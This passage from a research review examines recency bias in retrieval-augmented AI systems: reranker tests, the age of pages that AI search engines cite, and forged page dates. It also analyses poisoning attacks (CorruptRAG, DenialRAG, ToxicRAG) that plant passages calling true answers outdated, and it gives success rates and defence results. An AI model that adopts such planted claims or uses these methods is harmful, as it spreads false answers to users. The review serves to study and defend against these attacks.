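| The same, plus re-dated and invented pages | 43.1% | 43.1% |
| The same, with web addresses hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% |

Outdated pages alone lowered these models' scores by about 6 points, a smaller drop than the older models had in HoH, although the questions and scoring differ. The off-target pages, many of them newer than the right one, lowered GPT-5.4 mini's score by another 9 points, but Qwen3.8-27B's by only another 2 points, or three questions. Each mixture contained a similar amount of text, so the kind of page mattered more than the length of the prompt.

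Hu and colleagues also tested a reranker that scored pages on both meaning and date, and it lowered accuracy in seven of eight comparisons. The exception was Qwen3.8-27B with web addresses hidden, where accuracy rose from 34.7% to 37.5%. With outdated pages only, GPT-5.4 mini fell from 64.6% to 62.5% and Qwen3.8-27B from 63.9% to 63.2%, differences of one to three questions. With off-target pages added, Qwen fell from 61.8% to 56.3%. These results are the most direct evidence on whether a date preference helps recent models, and they show no overall benefit even where the newest page was the right one.

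The models used dates to some extent. When Hu and colleagues swapped the dates of the outdated and correct documents, accuracy fell by 7.3 points. The position of the correct document seemed to matter little. With up to twenty outdated documents, GPT-5.4 mini scored 59.4% when the correct one was at the beginning, 57.8% when it was in the middle and 60.9% when it was at the end. That test used 64 questions, too few to rule out a modest effect, but a gap as large as the one Qwen2.5 7B showed in HoH would have been obvious.

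### Searches limited by date

A system can also restrict the period that a search covers. Xian, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use* with agents, which are models that decide for themselves when to search. GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o filled in missing words in the abstracts of papers about scientific breakthroughs. Their Google searches covered only material up to a cutoff date, which was three years before the paper's publication, at its publication, or three years after. The main score measured how close in meaning the completed abstract was to the original.

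The date limit on searches affected the results, though less in the more capable models. This is only weak evidence for preferring newer text, because a search that extends past the publication date can return the abstract itself, so a later limit may help just by making the answer available. The more capable models may also have relied less on the search because they had memorized famous abstracts in training.

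In a second experiment, Xian and colleagues let the agents choose among search tools that each covered a single year. Telling the agents to reason step by step led them to explore more dates. When half the words were missing from abstracts published in 2015, this instruction raised GPT-4-turbo's score from 0.78 to 0.86 but lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's from 0.79 to 0.61. Letting a model choose the date range seems to help only if it can work out which period it needs.

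### Which questions gain and which lose

Few studies test questions for which a newer date should make no difference. The clearest comparison is in *FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which measured how well rerankers handle changing and stable facts. For changing facts, it matched dated records, such as a footballer's clubs, with old and new revisions of Wikipedia pages. Each question came with one right passage and fifty others, some outdated and some current but without the answer. For stable facts, it used Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, and gave every question and passage a random date.

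The table shows mean average precision, which is 100 when all the right passages rank above all the others. Each method below the first row changes or replaces the default use of the same model, Qwen3-Reranker-8B.

| Method | Changing facts | Stable questions, random dates |
|---|---|---|
| Default instruction | 62.4 | 60.9 |
| TempRALM | 77.8 | 40.3 |
| MRAG | 78.4 | 59.2 |
| FreshPrompt-style examples | 57.6 | 61.4 |
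| Training on both kinds of question | 76.3 | 61.5 |
| Instruction tuned mainly for changing facts | 79.2 | 59.4 |
| Instruction tuned mainly for stable facts | 68.9 | 62.3 |

Ranking passages with TempRALM's date score improved performance by 15 points on changing facts but lowered it by 21 on stable ones. MRAG and the instruction tuned mainly for changing facts gained slightly more on changing facts and lost less than 2 points on stable ones, so most of that loss was avoidable. Training on both kinds of question gained 14 points on changing facts without any loss on stable ones. To tune the instructions, An and colleagues had a program examine ranking mistakes, rewrite the instruction to correct them, and combine versions that did well on different kinds of question. FreshPrompt-style examples did not help with changing facts, but FreshPrompt was designed for writing answers, not ranking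 passages.

These scores measure ranking among candidates that always included the right passage. MRAG's good result here is therefore consistent with its poor result in HoH, where it often failed to find the right passage. The random dates are also artificial, since the dates of real pages about stable facts may be related to the pages' quality.

An and colleagues also tested 19 rerankers and concluded that they favour older, more detailed text. Between 84% and 98% of the passages wrongly ranked above the right one were outdated. That range is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the fifty candidates was outdated. If 90% of them were, a reranker that made its mistakes at random would give a similar figure.

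This conclusion and Fang and colleagues' finding that newer dates move passages up the list can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Both studies tested GPT-4o. In *FRESCO*, it ranked the right passage in the top five for 99% of questions with wording such as "most recent", but usually not first. A slight preference for new dates may be strong enough to change the ranking of passages about stable facts but too weak to lift a current page above a nearly identical old one.

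Preferring newer passages can hurt accuracy more on historical questions, where only the older text is right, than on questions that both texts answer equally well. The German legal questions in *Asking For An Old Friend* include a case from March 2017, in which a police officer orders a blood test for a suspected drunk driver without asking an available judge. The order was unlawful at the time but would have been lawful after the law changed in August 2017. On 113 such questions, the judging model gave full marks for the legal outcome at the following rates.

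| Model | No documents | Web search | Statutes filtered by date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 64% | 79–81% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% | 40% | 44–50% |

*Ranges cover two ways of choosing paragraphs from the filtered statutes.*

The filter, which keeps only the version of a law in force on the date of the events, also worked on 115 questions about recent amendments, where ChatGPT-5.1's accuracy rose from 40% without documents to 83% with filtered documents. Part of the advantage over web search must come from having a clean collection of statutes, but removing only the date filter substantially lowered accuracy on a subset of the questions. The paper describes its evidence of recency bias as mixed. Web search's weaker results on older cases may simply mean that the web has less material on old law.

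Preferring newer text helps most when a question is about the present and the search returns several versions of the same record. Examples include questions about current office-holders, team members and software releases. Even then, the wording of the question matters. Qwen3-Reranker-8B scored 66.3 on changing facts when the question used words such as "most recent", and 58.5 when only the present tense implied a request for the latest facts.

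The date itself doesn't help a system answer questions whose answers stay the same, and a fixed bonus for newness makes those answers less accurate when it outweighs relevance. Preferring newer passages can also reduce accuracy on narrow questions, even if their answers change often, because a newer page about a related subject may replace the right one. Answers to historical questions become less accurate whenever the system favours the newest version over the one that applied at the time.

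A single recency weight cannot suit all these cases, and even a separate weight for each question may be too simple. Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026), in *How often do Answers Change?*, labelled 4,031 questions by how often their answers change and whether that rate is constant or depends on context. For instance, a question about a government's travel advice might need a page from this morning during a crisis, but a page from last year could be enough in a quiet period.

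## The age of pages that AI search engines cite

AI search engines such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity link to the pages behind their answers, so anyone can collect the links and check how old the pages are. Most analyses of this kind find that the cited pages are newer than those in Google's ordinary results. Unlike controlled experiments, these analyses cover live products and real pages, but it is hard to tell from them whether the model prefers newer pages or its search supplies newer ones. Many come from companies that sell "generative engine optimisation", meaning advice or software for getting pages cited.

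### Comparisons with Google

In *Navigating the Shift* (2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues at the University of Toronto compared three answer engines with Google. They gave each system 200 questions that asked for a ranking, 100 about consumer electronics and 100 about cars, and collected up to ten pages per question. They looked for a date in each page's code and visible text. If a page gave both a publication date and a date of last change, they used the publication date.

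| System | Electronics: median age | Electronics: pages dated | Cars: median age | Cars: pages dated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 62 days | 93% | 148 days | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 80 days | 93% | 162 days | 73% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 90 days | 63% | 217 days | 43% |
| Google | 130 days | 62% | 493 days | 44% |

All three engines cited newer pages than Google returned, but the median ages exclude pages without a date. This hardly matters for Claude's electronics pages, because even if every undated page were older than every dated one, the true median would only move to the 54th percentile of the dated pages' ages. Google and Perplexity had dates for fewer than half their car pages, so the undated pages could in principle put the true median anywhere.

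Chen and colleagues tried to correct for this with a freshness score, which is the average of 1/(1 + age in days) over the dated pages, multiplied by the share of pages with dates. On this score GPT-4o narrowly overtakes Claude for electronics. But the score treats undated pages as infinitely old, and it depends almost entirely on pages a few days old. A page from today scores 1, while a page of Claude's median age, 62 days, scores 0.016.

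The systems also drew on different kinds of website. On a separate set of 300 electronics questions, independent media and review sites made up 65% of Claude's sources and 41% of Google's, while forums and other social sites made up 1% of Claude's and 34% of Google's. If review sites publish new buying guides more often than forums start new threads on the same product, part of the age gap comes from the mix of sites each system cites. *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025), an earlier paper by the same team, gives the same two medians for Claude, so the data probably come from 2025, earlier than the publication date suggests.

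Ahrefs, which sells search optimisation software, analysed a much larger sample of 17 million URLs from AI engines and Google (Law, 2025, *New Study*). The pages that ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini and Copilot cited were 1,064 days old on average, compared with 1,416 days for Google's ordinary results. These ages are far higher than the Toronto medians, partly because a few very old pages can raise an average and partly because the questions were different.

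Law counted a page's age from the day Ahrefs' crawler first saw it, which can be long after publication. When he counted from the last update, the age gap between the AI engines and Google shrank from 352 days to 138. For one set of ChatGPT citations, the average time since the last update (989 days) was longer than the average time since the first sighting (958 days). That can happen if the crawler discovered many pages long after their last change.

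### Disagreement about which engine cites the newest pages

Moore and Dunne (2026), in *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?*, collected about 2.1 million citations over six months. They work for Discovered Labs, which sells optimisation for AI answers, and its analysts wrote the questions for 19 business-software companies. The medians are based on 101,063 observations with usable dates, about 5% of all the citations. Moore and Dunne could date 80.6% of the 10,042 pages they crawled for their main analysis, so the share is probably low more because of the limits of crawling than because pages lacked dates.

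Their ranking of the engines is the reverse of Law's for the three that both studies cover.

| Engine | Moore and Dunne: median age | Law: average age |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 5.1 months | not covered |
| Google AI Overviews | 6.0 months | 1,432 days |
| Gemini | 7.8 months | 1,118 days |
| ChatGPT | 8.0 months | 958–1,023 days |

*The range for ChatGPT covers two kinds of link in its answers.*

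The studies differ in subject, year, dating method and type of average, and any of these could change the order. Evidence from another company, the marketing agency Seer Interactive, is consistent with Moore and Dunne's findings. Its *Study* (2026) reports that 75% of 7,683 pages cited by ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity showed an update within the past year. In an earlier count, Seer found that AI Overviews favoured recent content more strongly than ChatGPT or Perplexity did.

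The age of cited pages also varies with the type of page. Moore and Dunne found that the median age of cited pricing pages was 3.3 months for Claude and 14.0 months for ChatGPT, while the engines differed much less on pages that compare products. Any single figure for the age of an engine's sources therefore depends heavily on what people ask it.

### Urgent questions get newer pages

The clearest evidence comes from *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (Zhen, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers put 614 questions to the web and app versions of Doubao, DeepSeek, Tencent Yuanbao and Qwen, three times each. They collected 160,860 citations and could calculate an age for about 63% of them. They work for the company behind Aidso, a tool for monitoring AI search.

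The median age of the cited pages was 18 days for high-urgency questions, 52 for medium and 101 for low. Of the dated pages cited for urgent questions, 61% were less than about a month old, compared with 32% across the whole dataset. Based on the reported effect size, a page cited for an urgent question would be newer than one cited for a less urgent question about 76% of the time. This fell to about 60% when the researchers instead sorted the full set of questions by their wording.

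The study used roughly 20 questions at each level of urgency, so a few unusual topics could shift the medians despite the large number of citations. The direction of the result is more reliable, since it also held within individual websites. Pages from the same site were on average about 45 days newer when cited for urgent questions than for less urgent ones, so the engines were not just switching from reference sites to news sites.

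Zhen and colleagues also fitted an exponential curve to the ages and reported half-lives of 39 days for urgent questions and 68 for the least urgent. If the ages followed such a curve, the half-life would equal the median, but the medians were 18 and 101 days. Either the curve fits poorly or the two sets of figures group the questions differently. The medians are easier to interpret because they don't depend on the curve.

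AirOps, another company that sells tools for visibility in AI search, found a similar pattern in ChatGPT's citations. Over 60% of the commercial pages that ChatGPT cited had been updated in the past six months, and only one in five was more than a year old. For informational questions, nearly a third of the cited pages were more than a year old.

Citing newer pages for urgent questions is sensible, but the counts do not show whether the engines adjust by the right amount, because none of them relates the accuracy of the answers to the age of the sources. Some of the adjustment would also happen if engines ignored dates, since a question about this week's storm, for example, has no relevant pages from last year.

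### Comparing pages of the same website

A large news site may attract more citations than a small blog and also publish more often. In a comparison across websites, its new pages would seem to be cited because they are new, when the real cause could be the site's reputation. Comparing each page only with others on the same website removes this problem.

Chen and Koudas, of the University of Toronto, compared pages within the same website, using 12,038 pages on 1,120 websites. Over 90 days in mid-2026, a monitoring platform they operate collected answers from GPT-5.4 nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Perplexity's Sonar to 651 questions about home internet in the United States. Pages one standard deviation older than others on their site got 5.1% fewer citations, while pages whose titles matched the questions one standard deviation better got 14.1% more.

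The age effect passed four of five tests of robustness. It failed the one that repeatedly refits the data with a method that keeps only the most useful features, which did not choose page age often enough. The effect also varied between engines and markets:

| Sample | Change in citations per standard deviation of age |
|---|---|
| All pages, home internet | −5.1% |
| Internet providers' own sites | −10.6% |
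| Third-party sites | −4.2% |
| ChatGPT only | −4.2% |
| Gemini only | −5.2% |
| Perplexity only | +1.9% (not significant) |
| Second market, business software | −2.8% (passed one test of five) |

The crawler downloaded each page once, after the 90 days had ended, and about 63% of the URLs gave usable text. If a page's date was later than the midpoint of the period in which engines cited it, Chen and Koudas treated its age as missing. This is reasonable, but it removes the ages of pages whose owners changed them soon after that midpoint, and those owners may be the ones who keep their pages most current.

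Moore and Dunne ran a similar comparison on 4,015 pages from their clients' and competitors' websites and found the opposite effect, with older pages receiving about 4% more citations per standard deviation. When they split the citations by date, the figure was about +25% for the months before April 2026 and −9% for April alone. They concluded that the age effect was not stable over time.

The change of sign could be explained by how long each page was available to be cited. A page published in March had only a few weeks to collect citations before April, while a page from the previous year had the whole earlier period. In April both were available all month, so the comparison was fairer, and the newer page had a small advantage. The same problem would make the Toronto study's 5.1% slightly too low, since some of its pages appeared partway through the 90 days. Even so, age seems to matter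 much less among pages on the same website than the raw medians suggest.

Studies that pool websites can make the link between freshness and citation look much stronger. Kumar and Palkhouski (2025), of Berkeley and Wrodium Research, scored 1,100 pages that Brave, Google AI Overviews or Perplexity had cited. In *AI Answer Engine Citation Behavior*, they report a correlation of 0.68 between citation and a score called "Metadata & Freshness". The score rewards visible timestamps, dates in the page's code and current site maps. An old page with tidy markup could therefore score well, so the correlation is weak evidence about age. It also compares pages across websites. Chen and Koudas found that structured markup in general appeared to bring 7.5% more citations in such comparisons, but the advantage disappeared when they compared pages within the same website.

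### Whether the search or the model prefers newer pages

An engine can cite newer pages because its search finds them or because the model picks them from the search results. Zhen and colleagues attribute the effect of urgency to retrieval and selection rather than to the order of citations in the answer, because a page's age had almost no correlation with the position of its citation (0.041). But their data contain only cited pages, so they cannot separate retrieval from selection. Doing so would require a record of the pages that the search found but the answer did not cite.

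Chen and Koudas sent their questions to ChatGPT's model again through an interface that lists its search results. All 22,315 URLs the model cited were on those lists. For a typical question, the search returned 26 pages and the answer cited 3. How often a page appeared in the search results and how high it ranked explained 32% of the variation in citations between pages of the same website, while all the measured page features together, including age, explained 2.8%.

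This means the search could make the sources much newer. The model writes its own search queries and often adds the current year. A page called "Best fibre providers 2026" then matches the query better than one called "Best fibre providers 2023", even if the search ignores publication dates. Counting citations would not distinguish this effect from a preference for new pages.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, recorded which pages ChatGPT's website retrieved and which it cited for 80 questions from real users, half in English and half in Chinese. In their main comparison, they ran each question 20 times on GPT-5.3 Instant and 20 times on GPT-5.5 Instant. They report whether newer pages were more likely to be cited once retrieved, but not how old the pages were.

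The chance that a cited page was newer than an uncited one from the same search was 0.482 for GPT-5.3 and 0.535 for GPT-5.5. Neither differs reliably from 0.5, the value expected if age does not predict citation. A page's position in the search results predicted citation better, at 0.561 and 0.623. With only 80 questions, the test could have missed a small preference for newer pages, but it would probably have detected a strong one.

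This is consistent with the earlier two-source experiment, in which GPT-5.2 nearly always cited the newer review first. Real search results differ in relevance, detail and source, so the date alone seldom decides which one the model cites. If the search has already removed most old pages, the pages left for the model to choose from also differ less in age.

The model may not always receive a date. Ahrefs' *Why ChatGPT Cites One Page Over Another (Study of 1.4M Prompts)* (2026) examined the data that ChatGPT 5.2 stored with each search result. For results from its general web search, this data included a publication date for 34% of the cited pages and 49% of the uncited ones. ChatGPT could still have read a date in the text of a page it opened.

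Across all types of source in the same data, 36% of cited pages had a date, compared with 93% of uncited pages. The gap arose because 68% of the uncited pages came from Reddit, through a separate feed that supplies dates automatically, not because ChatGPT avoided dated pages. Ahrefs drew no conclusion about dates from these figures and warned that other studies of cited and uncited pages could be skewed in the same way.

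Undated pages are a problem for nearly every count of how old cited pages are. Search Atlas' *URL Freshness in LLM Responses*, from another seller of search optimisation software, began with 150,000 citations and found publication dates for 14,681 URLs. News articles and blog posts usually carry a date, while product pages, manuals and reference pages often do not. If the undated pages are mostly older, the published medians make the pages that AI engines cite look newer than they are. If they are mostly pages that companies keep current, such as price lists, the medians make the cited pages look too old. Extracting more dates would help only if those dates were right, and publishers can change them.

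None of the counts compares the cited pages with all the pages that could have answered the question. If 70% of the useful pages about this year's laptops appeared in the past three months, an engine that chose among them at random would take 70% of its citations from those months, even with no preference for new pages. Google's results are an imperfect substitute for this baseline because Google has its own ways of weighing age. A better test, which none of these studies ran, would change the visible dates on a random half of otherwise similar live pages and record how often each engine retrieves them and how often it cites them.

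## Attacks that present a false claim as an update

An attacker can spread a false answer by writing a passage that claims sources with the true answer are outdated and newer information supports the false one. If a search returns this passage alongside honest ones, the disagreement looks to the model like an ordinary conflict between an old fact and a new one, even without a forged date.

The attack works only if the search finds the passage and the model then believes it. Attackers write the passage to closely match the question they expect, so that the search will find it. They need a way to add text to the collection, such as editing a wiki or publishing a page that a crawler will copy, but they don't need access to the model or the search program. They must also know the question in advance, and the right answer if the passage is going to dismiss that answer.

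### CorruptRAG

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, the attack that later studies use as their standard example, in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. One version uses fixed wording, and the other uses a language model to rewrite it as about 30 words of ordinary prose. The researchers took 100 questions from each of three collections: Natural Questions, HotpotQA (whose questions combine facts from several pages) and MS MARCO (searches on Bing). They planted one passage per question, and the system retrieved five passages for each answer.

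The comparison attack was PoisonedRAG, an earlier method that asserts the false answer without mentioning the true one. It normally plants five passages per question, but here it was limited to one. The table gives attack success rates, or the share of targeted questions for which the model gave the attacker's answer.

| Model | PoisonedRAG, one passage | CorruptRAG, fixed wording | CorruptRAG, rewritten |
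|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 54–60% | 87–92% | 86–94% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69–83% | 92–98% | 95–97% |
| GPT-4o | 52–67% | 84–89% | 85–89% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 57–77% | 94–97% | 92–94% |

*Ranges cover the three collections. The PoisonedRAG figures are for its black-box version, which needs no access to the search program.*

CorruptRAG did better with every model, but it often competed with few passages that supported the right answer. In a check of 50 questions without any attack, most had fewer than three such passages among the five retrieved.

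All four models are now old. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, August 2026) tested the rewritten version on eight models, using 100 questions from each of the same collections. It succeeded on 80% to 91% of questions with GPT-5.2, 69% to 91% with GPT-5.5 and 46% to 60% with DeepSeek-V4-flash. For GPT-4o, the range was 36% to 57%, far below the original result, so rates from different studies are not directly comparable.

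Zhurekbay and colleagues counted any reply containing the false answer as a success, even when the model mentioned it only to reject it. In Korn's test of GPT-5-mini (*Architecture Matters*, 2026), about 92% of replies contained the false answer, while 83% adopted it. The GPT-5.5 figures may therefore be somewhat too high, but the attack clearly still worked on that model. Nobody appears to have published such a test on GPT-6 or Claude Fable models.

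### Defences

Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested four defences. Rewording the question before the search lowered CorruptRAG's success by 5 or 6 points on Natural Questions and by 17 or 18 on MS MARCO. Two other defences came from work on prompt injection, in which a planted text gives the model orders. They did little against CorruptRAG, because its passages make false claims instead of giving orders. Telling GPT-4-turbo to ignore instructions in the retrieved text changed CorruptRAG's success by at most 3 points. A detector that looked for explicit instructions caught 83% to 96% of planted orders but at most 10% of the CorruptRAG passages.

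The fourth defence added five passages supporting the right answer and raised the number of retrieved passages to ten. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 69–83% to 1–17%, while CorruptRAG's fell from 92–98% to 72–81%. Several accurate passages normally outweigh a false one because independent sources seldom make the same mistake. But if a fact had changed last week, every older passage would be wrong in the same way, so their agreement would prove little. Five more passages with the old answer therefore give a model that accepts the claimed change little reason to switch back.

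Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) later tested four stronger defences on GPT-4o-mini in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. InstructRAG tells the model to be sceptical of retrieved text. AstuteRAG has the model reconcile the passages with its own knowledge. RobustRAG answers from separate groups of passages and takes a vote. TrustRAG groups similar passages and removes those that look suspicious. The retrieval scores are too high for one poisoned passage per question, so Zhang, Xin and colleagues seem to have planted several, whereas Zhurekbay and colleagues planted only one.

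| Defence | GPT-4o-mini, several passages | GPT-4o-mini, one passage | GPT-5-mini, one passage | GPT-5.2, one passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 79% | 83% | 82% |
| Rewording the question | 83% | 81% | 76% | 79% |
| InstructRAG | 62% | 41% | 24% | 20% |
| AstuteRAG | 69% | 20% | 66% | 4% |
| RobustRAG | 26% | 13% | 15% | 20% |
| TrustRAG | 4% | 66% | 62% | 72% |

*Success of the rewritten CorruptRAG passage on Natural Questions.*

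TrustRAG nearly eliminated the attack in one study and barely reduced it in the other, probably because the number of planted passages differed. Several poisoned passages about the same question resemble one another and form a group that TrustRAG can remove, but a single poisoned passage has no others to be grouped with.

AstuteRAG worked very well with GPT-5.2, but these tests would not show whether it also rejects true updates. The questions come from older collections, and the models had probably learned many of the answers in training. If a fact has changed since training, a defence that relies on the model's own knowledge, as AstuteRAG does, may reject a true update for the same reason that it rejects a false one. Voting may also reject a true update when only one of the retrieved pages reports it. A fair test of either defence would include both true and false updates and count how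 many of each the system accepts.

Adding correct text to the collection also makes the attack less successful. When Zhang, Xin and colleagues added correct answers to the Natural Questions collection at two scales, the success rate of the rewritten CorruptRAG passages fell from 88% to 50% and then to 20%. Much of this decline occurred because the correct passages increasingly pushed the poisoned ones out of the top five retrieved.

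The design of the whole system can affect an attack's success as much as an added defence. Korn planted one CorruptRAG passage for each of 921 questions and compared four systems, all using GPT-5-mini. Success was measured only on questions that each system had answered correctly without the attack. The attack succeeded on 81.9% of these questions with ordinary RAG, 43.8% with an agent that could search repeatedly, and 24.4% with a system that wrote code to inspect and compare passages. The code-writing system worked through about 2,600 passages per question instead of ten, so its lower rate could come from its method or from having more honest text. It was about twelve times slower than ordinary RAG. The fourth system, in which ten copies of the model debated one passage each, had a rate of 45.5%, but it answered only 56.6% of questions correctly even without an attack.

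Published results for filters that screen out poisoned passages need particular caution. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) examined 21 evaluations of defences against poisoning. In at least 13 of them, the test passages had a recognisable feature left by the way researchers built them, such as an unusual length. A filter can score well by detecting that feature without assessing whether the claim is false. When Kumar and Sahaym removed one such feature from PoisonedRAG's passages, a published filter missed 76% of them, up from 19%. Twelve of the evaluations also did not report how many honest passages the filter would block at its working setting. This number is especially important for update attacks, because many honest pages also describe an earlier answer as outdated.

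### A longer story of change

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack that replaces the bare claim of an update with a story. The passage states the accepted answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and lists institutions that supposedly agree on the new answer. In one published example, the passage claims that newly found studio contracts show that Hugh Grant, not Greg Wise, played Willoughby in the 1995 film of *Sense and Sensibility*. The language model that writes the passage also checks whether the passage produces the false answer, and can revise it up to twice.

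The tests used 100 questions from each of the same three collections and four small models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. ToxicRAG succeeded on 86% to 91% of Natural Questions, 74% to 80% of HotpotQA and 61% to 63% of MS MARCO questions. CorruptRAG's rewritten version succeeded on 55% to 77% across the same models and collections. ToxicRAG beat the best rival attack by up to 11 percentage points in eleven of the twelve comparisons and tied in the other.

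These leads are too small to establish that the story works better than a short claim. In a separate run with Llama 3 8B and the same search program and settings, ToxicRAG's success rate was 71% on Natural Questions instead of 88%, and 70% on HotpotQA instead of 80%. The program also drew questions separately for each attack, so the attacks may have faced different ones. The poisoned passages also had unusually few honest passages to compete with. For Natural Questions, the collection contained about 120 honest passages and 100 poisoned ones, whereas the full collection has 2.7 million passages.

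Lu and colleagues varied several parts of the design but always kept the story of change and the claimed consensus. Neither asking for 5 institutions instead of 25 nor allowing more revisions made much difference. Passages of 150 to 250 words worked best, possibly because of the story, the extra detail or a closer match with the question. The results therefore do not show which part makes the attack work. Lu and colleagues did not test any defences.

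### Time wording or plain denial

Zhang, Chen and colleagues attribute CorruptRAG's success to language models' tendency to trust recent information. But CorruptRAG's passages also include the true answer and describe it as incorrect, which PoisonedRAG's do not. The difference in success between the two attacks could therefore come from this denial, the wording about time, or both.

Their example questions ask about facts that don't change over time. One asks which part of a cell is the centre of heredity, and another which country hosted and won the first football World Cup, in 1930. In the earlier formula, p is therefore zero, so the claim that an answer is outdated deserves no weight. New evidence could correct a historical record, but then the old answer would have been wrong from the start rather than outdated. CorruptRAG's wording blurs this distinction by describing the same answer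 as both outdated and incorrect.

The researchers also deleted the words "outdated", "latest", "incorrect" and "correct" from the passages, one at a time. Success remained between 90% and 99%. The largest drop, from 97% to 91%, followed the removal of "latest" from the fixed version on Natural Questions. No single word is essential, but references to time may still matter. No version removed both "latest" and "outdated", so every passage still appealed to the latest data, called the other sources outdated, or both.

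Zhurekbay and colleagues tested full and shortened versions of their own attack, DenialRAG, on four models. The full passages name the right answer, call it a misconception, explain why earlier sources reported it and end with invented records supporting the false answer. For Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V4-flash, replacing the explanation with one sentence of denial lowered the attack's success rate by only 1 to 3 points on average, while removing the denial altogether lowered it by 12 to 19 points. A plain denial thus seems to provide most of the gain in success with these models. The explanation mattered more for GPT-5-mini, where the success rate fell from 74% with the full passage to 61% with the single sentence, only 6 points above the version with no denial.

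Comparing whole attacks also suggests that models differ. The next table includes AuthChain, an attack that supports the false answer with invented authorities and generally does not mention the true one.

| Model | Plain claim (PoisonedRAG) | Authorities (AuthChain) | Denial (DenialRAG) | Update (CorruptRAG) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 67% | 85% | 90% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 79% | 86% | 72% |
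| GPT-4o-mini | 51% | 73% | 85% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 52% | 52% | 46% |
| GPT-5-mini | 47% | 60% | 74% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 63% | 69% | 84% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 38% | 40% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 43% | 44% | 52% | 52% |

*Average success over the three collections, without defences, calculated from the results of Zhurekbay and colleagues.*

DenialRAG did better than CorruptRAG on the four older models, but CorruptRAG did better on the three GPT-5 models, by 3, 15 and 39 points. On GPT-5.5, neither the denial nor the authorities worked better than a plain false claim, but presenting the claim as an update nearly doubled its success. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a strong model can check a denial against its stored knowledge, but cannot use that knowledge to tell whether newer information exists. This is plausible, and would mean that better knowledge protects a model less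 against false updates than against other false claims.

The comparison still does not isolate the effect of mentioning time, because DenialRAG's passages mention it too. In the published example, about the number of episodes in a television series, the passage attributes the right number to "earlier summaries" and the wrong one to "updated" records. The two attacks also differ in length and detail, and only CorruptRAG claims that many sources are outdated. That claim may matter most, since it gives the model a reason to discount all the genuine passages.

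Korn gave GPT-5-mini the same false answer in two forms, an ordinary encyclopaedia-style passage or a CorruptRAG passage. On questions where the search found both, the CorruptRAG form succeeded 32 percentage points more often with ordinary RAG. Again, the forms differ in several ways, including length and whether they contain a denial. The model repeated "outdated", "latest data" or "incorrectly" from the passage in 34% of the wrong answers that CorruptRAG caused. For example, when asked who has won the most Gold Gloves at shortstop in baseball, it acknowledged that many sources name Ozzie Smith but followed "the latest data" and chose Omar Vizquel. The searching agent repeated such words in 63% of its wrong answers. Replies therefore often include the passage's wording, but "incorrectly" is part of the denial rather than the claim of an update, and a model can repeat a phrase that did not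 determine its choice.

None of these studies compares the same denial with and without a claim about time. A clean test would use four versions of each false passage, all equally long and equally easy to retrieve: one that only states the false answer, one that also denies the true answer, one that instead adds update wording, and one that does both. Comparing them would show how much each element contributes and whether the two reinforce each other, which the GPT-5.5 figures weakly suggest.

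Nobody appears to have tested a phrase such as "as of this year" on its own in a poisoned passage either. The nearest evidence is the "most current" label described earlier, which made one small model follow old documents more often but had no clear effect on another. That label was outside the document, so a model may treat it as the system's own description, whereas an attacker's phrase is part of the passage. A test of such phrases should also include facts that cannot change, such as the winner of the 1930 World Cup. If the phrase made a model more likely to believe a false claim about such a fact, that would be a recency bias.

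## Forged dates and ways to check them

Someone can also make old or invented text look new by changing the date beside it, which often means editing a single field. Whether this works depends on which date the search system reads and whether it compares that date with an independent one.

### Dates a publisher controls and dates it does not

To find out how old cited pages were, Chen and colleagues looked for dates in metadata tags, structured data (a machine-readable block with fields such as "dateModified"), time tags and the visible text. The publisher writes all of these, as well as the sitemap, a file that lists a site's pages for crawlers and can give each page a "lastmod" date.

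Agreement among a page's visible, structured and sitemap dates is weak evidence that they are genuine, because the same publishing software can fill in all of them. In *Influence your byline dates in Google Search*, Google asks publishers to make the visible and structured dates match, and says it estimates a page's date from several factors because any one of them can be wrong. Zyppy's *How Sites With Less SEO Win Google + 4 More SEO Tips* reports that Google makes a yes-or-no decision about whether to trust the lastmod dates in a site's sitemap.

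Independent dates come from somebody else's records.

| Date | Who sets it | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Visible text, metadata, structured data, sitemap | The publisher | Only what the publisher declares |
| First sighting by a crawler | The crawler's operator | A page existed at that address by that day |
| Archive copy | The archive | That exact text existed by that day |
| Registration timestamp | The registry | Somebody registered the item on that day |

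An archive copy or a crawler's first sighting proves that a text existed by a certain date, but the text may have appeared years earlier. The page ages that Law counted from a crawler's first sighting are therefore minimums.

Registration timestamps can expose new text that has been backdated. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, searched Zenodo, a research repository run by CERN, for the titles of two journals that do not exist. They found 1,655 records with AI-generated author names and publication dates from 2020 to 2023. Uploaders choose those dates, but DataCite, which registers the records' permanent identifiers, adds its own timestamps. According to these timestamps, 99% of the records were registered in March or April 2026.

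Researchers often deposit papers years after publishing them, so the gap between the two dates does not by itself prove forgery. Six other records in the same search were genuine papers that their authors had deposited. The fake records stood out because they had no link to a publisher's version and named journals that did not exist.

### Updates that change only the date

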